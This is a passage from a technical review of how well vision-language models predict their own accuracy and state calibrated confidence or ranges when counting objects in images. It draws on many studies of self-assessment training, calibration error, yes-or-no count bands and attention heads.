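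Experience can still improve a model's decisions without making it better at judging which tasks it can do. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure, and chose them so that the model could complete about half. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had not become better at distinguishing feasible contracts from infeasible ones, but it already had some of that ability, so becoming more selective was enough to earn money.

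### Training models on their own accuracy

A record describes only kinds of task that the model has already tried, so Kim and Moon also tested whether training could help a model predict its accuracy on new kinds. They fine-tuned three models on about 1,600 prompts at a time, with each model's own past accuracy as the correct answer. The prompts covered 31 narrower kinds of task and 109 image conditions, including every range of object counts except 1–3. They tested each model only on material left out of its training, so a model predicting its accuracy at counting had not been trained on any counting results.

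For comparison, they trained each model in the same way on the results of another model with similar overall accuracy but different strengths. The table shows the average overestimate, in percentage points, on new kinds of task. Negative numbers are underestimates.

| Model | Before training | After training on its own results | After training on another model's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +15.6 | +2.3 | −7.5 |
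| Gemma-4-31B | +12.8 | −0.9 | −9.1 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | +14.8 | +0.2 | +7.6 |

Training each model on its own results taught it to predict its overall accuracy, while training it on another model's results shifted its predictions towards that model's accuracy. But the models still predicted poorly which tasks were hard for them. Given two new kinds of task, they correctly identified the harder one in 48 to 68 percent of pairs after training on their own results, and in 52 to 63 percent after training on another model's.

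GLM-4.6V-Flash's residual correlation rose from about zero to +0.36 after training on its own results. But it rose to +0.40 after training on the results of Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a model that tends to be strong where GLM-4.6V-Flash is weak, so learning about itself cannot explain the increase. The uncertainty is large for all three models. For Gemma-4-31B, the advantage of training on its own results over another model's was +0.01, with an interval from −0.49 to +0.84.

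Training reduced the average overestimate on new image conditions from between 15 and 33 points to between 3 and 9. Kim and Moon combine object counts with the other conditions in these figures. A model could lower its average overestimate and still predict the same accuracy for every object count, which would be too low for photographs of three objects and too high for photographs of 40.

A different training method might do better. Kim and Moon point to the evolution strategy in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. It makes many slightly altered copies of a model, tests whether each copy's claims to know an answer match what it gets right, and moves the original towards the copies that scored best. On trivia questions, this raised the discrimination of a small Qwen2.5 model from 0.20 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and about 1 is moderate.

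Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, compared supervised training with reinforcement learning. Their text models had to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it on. After one form of supervised training, Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4 percent of a set of maths problems, close to the 81.8 percent it could solve. But only 79.0 percent of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had attempted every problem. Like the models that learned their average accuracy on visual tasks, it attempted about the right number of problems but misjudged which ones it could solve. Reinforcement learning raised the share of right decisions to 87.8 percent, although some of that gain could come from recognizing problems that are hard for any model.

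What a model learns from such training also depends on how far the new questions are from the old ones. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten text models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed the model's accuracy. On more distant questions, they followed its consistency, which means how strongly it favoured one option, right or wrong. Yax and colleagues define this as

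consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 in either case, but its chance of choosing the correct answer is 97 percent if it favours the right option and 1 percent if it favours a wrong one.

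If training works the same way for images, it could help with crowds, where a model's count often changes between attempts. It would help much less with a five-legged puma, because models give the same wrong number of legs almost every time.

The form of the question also matters. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained text models either to state a percentage with an answer or to choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Each kind of training improved the models' confidence judgments on its own task but did not reliably improve them on the other. Training on both together helped more broadly. Kim and Moon also trained their models on both formats, so practice with only one does not explain their weak results.

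### Handing work to a stronger system

Kim and Moon then tested whether the predictions were good enough to act on. A model passed 550 questions, 50 of each kind, to a stronger system, starting with the kind for which it had predicted the lowest accuracy. The researchers assumed that the stronger system answered every question correctly. They scored the order from −1 to 1, where 1 is the best order, starting with the kind on which the model's actual accuracy was lowest, 0 is a random order and −1 is the reverse of the best order.

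The 26 open models averaged 0.02 before training. Ordering the tasks by the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84. The three models in the training experiment averaged 0.10 before training, 0.59 after training on their own results, and 0.49 after training on another model's. Most of the gain from training on their own results came from GLM-4.6V-Flash, which rose from −0.48 to 0.74. Gemma-4-31B scored much higher after training on another model's results (0.70) than on its own (0.29).

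These figures suggest that looking up how other models perform on a counting job works better than asking the model itself. This is less useful for a model much stronger than those in the comparison. A user who relied on the open models' average would pass on to someone else crowded photographs that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could have counted.

### Five answers without marks

A model reveals more about its particular weaknesses once it starts answering. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of the same kind, without telling it whether it was right, and averaged the probability it gave to its own replies. They then applied the same residual calculation to this average as to the stated predictions.

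The correlation for the models' own answer probabilities averaged +0.26, with an interval from +0.18 to +0.34, compared with +0.12 for their stated predictions. It was above zero for 23 of the 26 open models and rose to +0.36 with all the questions of each kind. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions gave −0.01, so question difficulty alone does not explain the correlation. Of the two proprietary models that return these probabilities, GPT-6 Luna scored +0.46 with five questions and GPT-6.1 Terra scored +0.16. Their stated predictions had scored −0.03 and −0.45.

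This is no longer strictly an advance prediction, because the model has to try some of the work first. It is still practical, since a user can easily supply five unmarked photographs, but the signal is too weak to rely on alone. Ordering tasks by the signal gave a hand-off score of 0.11 with five questions and 0.22 with all of them, far below the 0.84 from other models' results. Kim and Moon did not test it on the six count ranges. Among the image conditions, they tried it only on lower resolution, where its correlation with a model's particular losses was +0.23.

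The models' stated confidence reflected little of this information. When Kim and Moon asked for it right after each answer, the correlation was +0.13, about the same as before the model had tried anything. They also trained Qwen3.5-9B to read five of its own unmarked answers and state its accuracy on that kind of question. As image conditions changed, this training made its predictions track its particular weaknesses better than training on other models' accuracy did. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to read the same answers, did about as well, so the advantage may have come from clues in the answers that any reader could see.

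## Stated percentages and ranges for hard-to-count photographs

Most people use a model through a chat window and never see its answer probabilities, so they can only ask how confident it is. An answer in words is hard to interpret. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which "possible" meant anything from 17 to 89 percent. A percentage is more precise, but for a large count it doesn't show whether the confidence is in the exact number or only in being close.

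A range removes that ambiguity. If a model gives many ranges, each with 95 percent confidence, about 95 in 100 should contain the true number. The share that actually contain it is called the model's coverage.

### Photographs from Japan

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, tested both stated percentages and ranges in December 2023. Their Japanese Uncertain Scenes set has 39 private photographs from Japan, which the models could not have seen in training. Sixteen of its 42 questions ask for a number. Some have a definite answer, such as 5 octopuses, 23 lamps or 201 pieces of sushi. For seven others, including those about a flock of birds and a bamboo grove, the researchers considered an exact count impossible or nearly so. The ideal reply to those seven was to give no number and state 0 percent confidence.

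Each prompt asked for an answer followed by a confidence between 0 and 100 percent. These are the results for all 42 questions:

| Model | Right answers | Average stated confidence | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 51.2% | 62.6% | 11.3 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 50.0% | 88.4% | 38.4 |

The two models were similarly accurate, but Gemini was much more overconfident. The figures combine counting with questions such as where a photograph was taken, so they don't show how confident either model was about its counts alone.

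The models could be badly overconfident even when there were few objects to count. Asked about the five octopuses, GPT-4V answered one and Gemini two, both with 100 percent confidence. For the birds, Gemini answered 100 with 80 percent confidence. GPT-4V gave no number and 0 percent confidence, and its stated reason was that the birds were moving, overlapping and too numerous. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro scored that reply as perfectly calibrated, so GPT-4V's lower calibration error is partly due to declining to give a count, not only to better percentages.

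The researchers also sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and correlated confidence with accuracy across the groups. Gemini's correlation was 1.0, but its p-value was also 1.0, as happens when a correlation is calculated from only two points. Its answers had apparently fallen into just two of the ten groups, too few to show confidence declining gradually as the number of objects increases.

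For six of the counting questions, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro also asked for a 95 percent range. They published five examples from each model:

| Objects | True number | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 5 | 1–1 | 1–1 |
| Lamps | 23 | 12–22 | 15–19 |
| Desserts | 20–30 | 0–2 | 11–17 |
| Wooden plaques or shrine gates | 30–35 | 99–121 | 37–47 |
| Sushi pieces | 201 | 155–159 | 155–165 |

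(The original table numbers the fourth row as a question about babies, but the true number fits only the plaques or the gates.)

None of the ten ranges included the true count. GPT-4V's range for the lamps missed by one, but its range for the sushi spanned only five numbers and ended 42 below the true count.

GPT-4V did better when the researchers asked for a mean and a standard deviation, which should carry the same information. For the plaques or gates, it gave a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of 5, which implies a 95 percent range of about 26 to 46. For the lamps, it gave 24 and 3, or about 18 to 30. Both ranges contain the true number. If the model estimated its own uncertainty consistently, the two formats should have produced similar ranges, but for the plaques or gates they did not overlap. The researchers asked each question only once, so some of the difference could be random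 variation between replies. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro treat this part of the study as a proof of concept.

### What 13 questions can establish

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, repeated the range test on 13 counting questions from the same set and added Claude 3 Opus. They used each photograph in its original form and with noise, blur or compression, each at five levels of severity, which made 16 versions of each question and 208 queries per model.

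In most conditions, the models' ranges contained the true number less than 25 percent of the time, although they were supposed to contain it 95 percent of the time. The models often made a reasonably close best guess but put such a narrow range around it that the true number fell outside. So their counting was better than their estimates of their own error. They also rarely declined to answer. GPT-4V declined 9 times in 208, Gemini twice and Claude never.

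Damaging the photographs had no clear effect on coverage, probably because coverage was already so low on the originals. On the set's other 29 questions, where the models gave percentages, accuracy fell as the damage increased but confidence did not fall to match. Kim and Moon found the opposite in advance predictions, where newer open models overestimated how much blur and noise would hurt their performance. A model may predict poor performance on a bad photograph when asked beforehand and still state too much confidence in its answer.

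Coverage below 25 percent on 13 questions means that at most three ranges contained the true number. A model whose ranges had a true coverage of 95 percent would do that badly less than once in a billion tests. The ranges on these photographs were much too narrow, and a larger sample would hardly change that conclusion.

Three successes in 13 are compatible with a true coverage of about 5 to 54 percent, so a model with three successes can't be reliably ranked above a model with one. The 208 queries help little because they reuse the same 13 scenes. A few reference answers are also debatable. Borszukovszki and colleagues give the number of birds as 250 to 280, although the earlier study considered the flock nearly uncountable. They also acknowledge that the bamboo question has no correct answer.

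The larger gap is that nearly all the questions are hard. To find out whether a model becomes less sure near its counting limit, researchers would need its ranges for 3, 6, 10 and 20 objects as well as for a flock of birds. Measuring 95 percent coverage to within 5 points takes about 73 photographs in each size group, so a test with six groups would need about 440.

### How wide should a range be?

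Suppose an observer looks at the birds and guesses 265. If their estimates follow Weber's law with a spread of 15 percent, the standard deviation is about 40 birds. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side:

265 ± 1.96 × 0.15 × 265 ≈ 187 to 343

This calculation bases the spread on the guess, but the spread actually depends on the true number, because guesses scatter more for larger flocks. Accounting for this raises the range to about 205 to 375. Both versions are much wider than the ranges the models gave. But if the same observer gave a range of only 5 percent on each side of the guess, it would contain the true number about 26 percent of the time, which is close to what Borszukovszki and colleagues measured.

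Coverage alone would reward a model for answering "between zero and a million" every time, so a fair test must also penalize width. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), a study of text models, proposes an interval score for this purpose. In its standard form, a lower score is better:

score = width + (2 / α) × distance from the range to the true number

Here α is the allowed share of misses, and the distance is zero if the range contains the true count. For a 95 percent range, α is 0.05, so each unit of distance adds 40 points to the score. GPT-4V's range of 155 to 159 pieces of sushi is 4 wide and falls 42 short of the true count, 201, so it scores 4 + 40 × 42 = 1,684. An observer with a 15 percent spread who also guessed 157 would state a range of about 111 to 203, which contains the true count and scores 92.

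The errors of more recent models give a rough idea of how wide their ranges would have to be. In *CountVideoBench*, GPT-5.4 was within 10 percent of the true number on 70.5 percent of the videos. If its errors followed a bell curve, its range would have to extend about 19 percent to each side to include the true number 95 percent of the time. Rong and colleagues gave GPT-5 a harder test that includes images of dense crowds. It was within 10 percent on 32.3 percent of the images and within 20 percent on 48.3 percent. The same calculation, applied to the second figure, gives a range of about 60 percent to each side, or 40 to 160 for a guess of 100.

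The range would probably need to be even wider, because GPT-5's errors include more very small and very large ones than a bell curve would. A range of 40 to 160 is not much use as a count, but a user who saw it would know to count another way. If a model's ranges reflected the limits of its ability, they would also vary in width, from narrow for a few lamps to very wide for a crowd.

### Evidence from newer models

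GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus were released in 2023 and early 2024, so their failures on five octopuses are weak evidence about current models. Some 2026 models can count 150 dots. Nobody appears to have published a test of the ranges that 2026 models give for their counts, so the closest evidence comes from tests on other quantities.

*Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on photographs of pavements. The researchers asked for each pavement's width repeatedly and built a range from the answers instead of asking the model for one, so similar answers produced a narrow range. Among the quarter of images with the narrowest ranges, the measured width fell outside the range for 77 to 90 percent, when it should have done so for 10 percent. Agreement between a model's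 answers was a poor sign of accuracy here, as it was for counting the legs of altered animals.

The researchers corrected the coverage with conformal prediction. This method uses images with known answers to measure how far the truth usually falls outside a model's ranges, then widens all later ranges by enough to reach the target. The best model's corrected ranges extended about 1 metre to each side, too wide to check most pavements against a 2-metre standard. The method also adds the same margin to every range, so it does not show which answers are unreliable.

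The margin also may not carry over to another kind of photograph. *Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets* (2026) used specialized image models to build 90 percent ranges for the weight of a meal. The ranges contained the true weight for 91 percent of photographs from the same source as the calibration data, but for only 32 and 49 percent in two other collections. A counting model's ranges could have a similar problem if they were calibrated on dots and then used on photographs. The study also found that a Qwen model's self-reported confidence did not track its errors.

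Asking for more certainty may not produce wide enough ranges. *LLMs are Overconfident* gave text models order-of-magnitude estimation problems and requested ranges at several confidence levels. As the requested level rose, the share of ranges that contained the true answer often stopped rising well short of it. The paper explains this by proposing that the models behave as if they considered only some of the plausible answers. If so, requesting 99 percent confidence will not make a model's range include the possibilities it left out.

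For stated percentages, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, provide a much larger test than the Japanese photographs. They asked models from 2024 and 2025 to reason step by step and state a confidence with each answer. The questions covered university subjects, videos, visual facts and mathematics, with no dedicated test of counting. These are the results for three of the benchmarks, with calibration error in points:

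| Model | University subjects: accuracy | Error | MathVista: accuracy | Error | MathVision: accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 4.7 | 50.0% | 24.2 | 56.0% | 11.1 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 17.4 | 48.5% | 38.8 | 52.4% | 32.7 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 24.5 | 46.7% | 47.4 | 51.0% | 44.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 32.1 | 47.9% | 48.5 | 43.0% | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8% | 39.2 | 49.9% | 46.6 | 40.8% | 58.0 |

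o3 was clearly the best calibrated. On MathVista its accuracy was almost the same as Qwen2.5-VL-72B's, but its calibration error was about half as large, so its advantage does not come only from getting more answers right. Xuan and colleagues credit training that lets o3 and o4-mini use images within their reasoning. With only two such models, both from OpenAI, other differences in training could also be responsible.

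Better calibration on exam-style questions does not necessarily extend to counting. For example, o4-mini was far more overconfident on Vo and colleagues' altered pictures than on any benchmark in this table.

In a test closer to counting from photographs, Xuan and colleagues presented the same information as either an image or text, such as a function shown as a graph or a formula. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's calibration error was 0.8 points with text and 35.3 with images. The model often made mistakes when it had to read the information from a picture, as it always must when counting from a photograph, but its confidence did not fall enough to reflect them.

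Xuan and colleagues tried to make the model account for this weakness by having it describe the image and rate its confidence in the description, then solve the problem with that rating in view. Across all the problems given as images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's calibration error fell from 43.1 to 36.5 points, but its stated percentages remained unreliable. Training may help more than prompting. *Linking Perception Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) rewards models during training for confidence that responds to what they can perceive.

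### Is stated confidence a kind of testimony?

All these studies judge confidence by comparing it with accuracy. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, calls this a category error when the confidence is expressed in words. The paper argues that calibration suits measurement-like signals such as answer probabilities, while "I'm 95 percent sure" is testimony, which we judge partly by whether the witness's reasons support the claim.

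The paper proposes three norms. The first is sensitivity to defeaters, which are facts that undermine a claim. A witness who counted 265 birds should become less sure on learning that a tree hid part of the flock, but not just because someone repeats "Are you certain?" The second is that confidence should fit the stated reasons, so a witness who mentions that the birds were blurred and overlapping should not also claim near certainty. The third is coherence across images and text.

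To illustrate the argument, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 thirty image-classification items. They added noise, covered parts of the images, challenged the model's answers in text, and pressured it without giving a reason. The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but when the images were mildly damaged, its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even as the evidence it cited became weaker.

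The thirty items illustrate this failure but are too few to show how common it is, and none of them tested counting. The paper also accepts that calibration detects the model's overconfidence, but argues that calibration cannot show that the model's own reasons should have made it less sure.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on what it reports seeing. It compared Qwen3-VL-4B with a version of the same model trained for better calibration. Each model described an image, reasoned, answered and stated a confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers then replaced one part of the reply with an alternative and checked whether the confidence changed. Replacing the image description left confidence nearly unchanged in about 40 percent of comparisons for the original model and 82 to 90 percent for the calibrated version,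 so training had made confidence less responsive to what the model reported seeing.

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of doubt in the reasoning, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". These phrases appeared in 22.5 percent of the original model's replies and 57.2 percent of the calibrated version's. Confidence measured just before each phrase and again after the sentence containing it showed no systematic fall in either model. These were small models solving mathematics problems, but the result suggests that a model's final percentage may not reflect the hesitations in its reasoning.

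One of their two summary measures subtracts a model's confidence when its reasoning is hidden from its confidence when the reasoning is visible, and counts a positive difference as good. But if the visible reasoning shows that the model lost track of a crowd halfway through, its confidence should fall, and this measure would lower its score for that. Their other measure avoids this problem by comparing confidence in correct reasoning with confidence in deliberately flawed reasoning.

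Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, also consider calibration insufficient, but they add further measurements instead of proposing a different category. They test whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent with one another. In counting, for example, a model should not assign a higher probability to "more than 200 birds" than to "more than 100".

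A more basic objection is that a model may not be able to testify at all. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that although text-trained models draw on human testimony, their own assertions lack its standing because the models do not take responsibility for them. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) sets two conditions for treating a language model's reports about its own mind as evidence. The report must refer to the state in question, and that state must have caused the report. For counting, the second condition would require a model's "60 percent" to come from its uncertainty about the particular photograph rather than from a habit of giving such numbers for crowds.

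Calibration is still an appropriate test. A user can check how often stated 95 percent ranges contain the truth, whether a person or a model states them, and a user with 200 photographs needs to know that. Researchers could also apply the norms of testimony to test a single photograph. They could ask for a range, cover part of the flock, and ask again for the total, including the hidden birds. The second range should be wider. People might also fail this test, since covering part of a game board hardly changed their confidence about which board held more pieces.

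## Yes-or-no questions about candidate counts

A model that answers with one number may still accept others when a user proposes them. Che and colleagues, who traced a count through a model's layers in *Counting Circuits*, also asked yes-or-no questions about candidate counts. They had noticed that models often hesitate to give an exact count when objects are hidden, blurred or densely packed, and a yes-or-no question avoids that hesitation.

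The model answers 101 yes-or-no questions about a single image. For a photograph of umbrellas, the first question is whether the image contains 0 umbrellas, and the rest substitute each number from 1 to 100. Each yes scores 1 and each no scores 0, and an unbroken run of yeses is the model's "yes band". For flocks and dense crowds, Che and colleagues proposed phrases such as "tens of" and "hundreds of" instead of numbers.

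A model can assign a low probability to each of several neighbouring counts, but if asked about them one at a time, it might accept 36, 37 and 38 and reject 50. The range of accepted counts would then show how wide its uncertainty is, without requiring it to interpret a phrase like "95 percent confidence".

Che and colleagues report bands for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With a few umbrellas in full view, the band was narrow and stable. In harder images it widened and the answers switched back and forth between yes and no. This invented example, which is not data from the study, shows the pattern:

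| Image | True number | Numbers accepted | Width of band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate umbrellas | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Twenty-one umbrellas, some overlapping | 21 | 17 to 26 | 10 |

If the second band were unstable, the model might accept 17, 18 and 20 but reject 19.

A band of ten numbers may not be too wide. When Che and colleagues asked a related model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to count 21 to 30 dots, it gave the exact count for 10 percent of images, and its root mean square error was 3.0. If those errors followed a bell curve centered on the true count, a 95 percent range for 21 dots would run from about 15 to 27.

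The study plots its bands but does not give their widths or how often they contain the true number. It reports that counting uncertainty "strongly correlates" with the band's stability, but has no separate measure of uncertainty to compare with the band. The photographs also differ in several ways, so it is unclear whether the number of objects, their overlap or their density widened the band. Showing the same 21 umbrellas spread out and then overlapping would help separate these causes.

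### From separate answers to a usable range

The band appears only when a researcher puts the 101 answers together. The procedure does not require the model to combine them, and the model can still reply with a single number if a user asks "How many?" A widening band is evidence of graded uncertainty in the model's behaviour, but it does not show that the model could state the band's limits or would decline to count.

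Che and colleagues did not ask for ranges or confidence. A simple extension would be to ask the same model for a 95 percent range on the same photograph. If it accepted each count from 17 to 26 when asked separately but gave a range of 20 to 22, its yes-or-no answers would contain information that the range left out.

A user could build the range instead, but 200 photographs would take 20,200 questions. Starting from the model's direct answer and moving outwards would take fewer, although it is hard to know where to stop if the answers keep switching between yes and no.

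The count a model gives when asked directly may fall outside the band of counts it accepts. In *Quantity Matters*, Zhang, Zhang and Wan (2024) asked four older models to confirm or reject counts of objects in photographs, including the models' own counts. Three of the models rejected their own count 16.5 percent of the time on average. The fourth, InstructBLIP, answered yes to almost every question.

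### Uncertainty or a habit of saying yes?

InstructBLIP would have a very wide band for almost any photograph, whether or not it was hard to count. To separate this habit from real discrimination, researchers can use two rates: how often a model says yes to true statements (H) and how often it says yes to false ones (F). *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which asks models whether two pictures show the same animal, uses the standard formulas:

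d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the model cannot tell true statements from false ones, and a negative c means it is biased towards answering yes.

Zhang and colleagues do not report these values, but we can estimate them from their results. They give each model's yes rate for statements with the true count, and its yes rate for an even mixture of statements with the true count and statements with a nearby number. Doubling the mixture's rate and subtracting the rate for true counts gives the rate for nearby numbers.

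| Model | Yes to true number | Yes to nearby number | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75% | 46% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 75% | 53% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 76% | 56% | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 99% | 98% | 0.4 | −2.2 |

InstructBLIP is only slightly worse than LLaVA-1.5-13B at telling the true number from its neighbours, but it leans much further towards yes.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B can't have such an extreme tendency, because its band for a few umbrellas would then cover nearly every number from 0 to 100. But it could be biased towards yes only when a picture is hard, which would widen the band just as uncertainty would.

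There is evidence that another model leans toward yes. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, gave LLaVA-1.5-7B pairs of questions that differed in a small detail, so that one answer was yes and the other no. On three of their benchmarks, the model answered yes 90 to 95 percent of the time, although yes was correct for at most half of the questions. They propose that the model defaults to yes when a coarse impression of the picture doesn't settle the question.

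They tested part of this explanation by shifting attention in the model's last eight layers from the fixed text before the image to the image and the question. On one benchmark, this raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 60 to 66 percent but barely changed it on questions with options A and B, from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. The problem therefore seems to depend partly on the yes-or-no format. The same change had little effect on Qwen2-VL-7B, a predecessor of the model with the yes bands.

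*VaPR* (2025) provides more direct evidence about that model's family, finding that fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL favoured yes even when the answer was no. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite lean in text models, which tended to answer no whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. The lean also varies widely among vision-language models, with c ranging from −1.10 to +1.45 in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). A wider band in one model than in another is therefore weak evidence of greater uncertainty unless researchers also measure each model's lean towards yes or no.

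A well-calibrated model that took the question literally would say yes only to statements that were more likely true than false. The estimator with a 15 percent spread has only a 13 percent chance of naming 20 objects exactly, so under that rule it would reject every number for a set that large, and the band would disappear instead of widening. A model with a wide band must be applying a looser standard. It may read "There are 18 umbrellas" as "There are about 18", or it may say yes when in doubt.

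Reversing the statement would help to tell these apart. Suppose there are 21 umbrellas and the model is unsure of the exact number:

| How the model answers | "There are 18 umbrellas" | "There are not 18 umbrellas" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any number that is close enough | Yes | No |
| Says yes when in doubt | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts only what is probably true | No | Yes |

The number of candidate counts that get a yes in both columns would measure the model's tendency to say yes. Because a model might misread "not", a second control could be to ask "Are there 18 or 21?" in both orders, which removes yes and no from the answers. Che and colleagues used neither control. They report one wording, in which yes always means accepting the number, so their experiment cannot separate uncertainty from a tendency to say yes in hard cases.

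### Is this subitizing?

Che and colleagues conclude that models can subitize and estimate much as people do. *GeoScope* (2026), a later paper on satellite images, cites their study for the finding that models count small numbers precisely and large ones only roughly.

Besides the yes bands, Che and colleagues cite evidence from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer. They used t-SNE, which draws each list as a point on a flat map and tries to keep similar lists close together. By the final layer, images with zero to four dots formed a separate cluster for each number, while the clusters for larger numbers increasingly overlapped. They interpret the separate clusters as the basis of subitizing and the overlap as the reason counting becomes less accurate.

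The t-SNE map is weak evidence for a boundary at four. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that t-SNE can produce the same well-separated clusters whether the original data are strongly or barely separated. The distances between the original hidden states would be better evidence.

Even if the separation is real, a single noisy sense of number could explain much of it. Under Weber's law, one dot and two should be easier to separate than nine and ten. Revkin and colleagues' comparison of 1, 2, 3 and 4 dots with 10, 20, 30 and 40, which have the same ratios, would also work on hidden states. If the clusters for the larger numbers overlapped much more than those for the smaller ones, that would suggest that the model represents small numbers in a special way.

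The amount of black in the picture is another possible cue. Every dot in these images has a radius of 4 pixels, so four dots cover exactly twice the area of two. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on images where total area grew with the number of objects and on images where it stayed fixed. The stronger models were right about equally often on both (78 and 79 percent), so they do not seem to rely on total area. The weaker models improved from 20 to 32 percent when total area was fixed. However, keeping total area fixed makes each object smaller as the number grows, which gives models a different cue.

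Che and colleagues criticize earlier studies for training classifiers to read counts from a model's internal states, because with simple synthetic images such a classifier can exceed 99 percent accuracy before the model has processed the picture. Their own map also uses simple dot images, so its clusters may partly reflect how easy the pictures are to tell apart.

Their claim about large quantities rests partly on the model distinguishing "tens of" pigeons from "millions of" pigeons. Humans can make much finer estimates, such as telling 20 objects from 25. A model could also reject "millions" without using the image, since hardly any photograph shows a million pigeons. Repeating the questions without the image would show how much the answers depend on it.

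The pattern may not extend to all models either. Che and colleagues tested three models on images of one to ten dots. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the exact number for 76 percent of images and was within one for 96 percent, which is consistent with small errors around a reasonable estimate. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the exact number for 24 percent. Its average error was 4.5, compared with 2.5 for always answering "5", although the 4.5 includes a penalty for replies without a usable number.

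### A possible difficulty signal

Che and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that carry the count. Each of its 28 layers has 28 attention heads, which move information between tokens. The researchers again swapped values between paired dot images, this time one head at a time, and measured how much the scores for the competing answers changed. Only 43 of the 784 heads had a substantial effect.

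To interpret these heads, they developed HeadLens, which translates what a single head contributes into the words it most favours. They describe a sequence:

- Heads in the first layer pick out colours and shapes.
- Heads mainly in layers 18 to 24 attend to the objects and favour number words.
- Heads in later layers attend less to the image and gather information about the count from earlier layers. For three heads in layer 26, the top word was the right number for 53 to 77 percent of images.

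One head in layer 23, which Che and colleagues call a difficulty-aware head, is more relevant to whether a model detects its limits. Its top words included "no" and "unnecessary" for a single dot, while for larger numbers they included digits and the Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible".

The evidence does not fully support this head's name. The head produced more words about difficulty when images had more dots, but that could reflect a general association between large numbers and hard tasks. A better test would check whether, among images with the same number of dots, these words appear more often when the model miscounts. Replacing the head's output affected the count, but the study does not test whether its difficulty words affect a yes-or-no answer or could lead to a warning.

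In the same study, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 8,000 simple drawings of dots and polygons and adjusted some of its attention heads, which raised its accuracy on dots from 76 to 89 percent. They compared where the model directed its attention before and after training, but they did not repeat the yes-or-no questions or report how the difficulty words changed. Those results would have been a good test of whether either signal follows the model's own limit. If the yes bands reflect what the model can count, they should narrow for the same pictures after training, and the difficulty words should appear only at larger numbers. If both signals instead reflect how crowded a picture looks, they should stay much the same.

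## Signals inside the model that the answer leaves out

When Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) showed LLaVA-1.5-7B a photograph of three baseball players, it answered "Four" with an answer probability of 0.92. But when they sampled several replies, the model often switched between four and three, which a user who gets only one reply would not see. Their study, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, also tested PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and all three models often gave wrong counts a probability above 90 percent.

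The model's attention to the photograph also had three separate centres. Mann and colleagues take this as a sign that the model picked out all three players and went wrong when it turned them into a number word. One photograph is weak evidence for that, and across 3,090 questions the number of separate centres had almost no correlation (0.001) with whether the answer was right.

### Asking ten times

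Self-consistency is the share of sampled replies that give the most common answer. If six out of ten replies are "four" and the rest are "three", self-consistency is 0.6. In Mann and colleagues' tests, answers that all ten replies agreed on were still wrong 9.2 percent of the time.

If the whole answer is a single token, sampling should provide no information beyond the answer's probability. A model that assigns "4" a probability of 0.92 will output "4" in about 92 of 100 unrestricted samples, so ten samples only approximate a probability that a researcher with access to the model can read directly.

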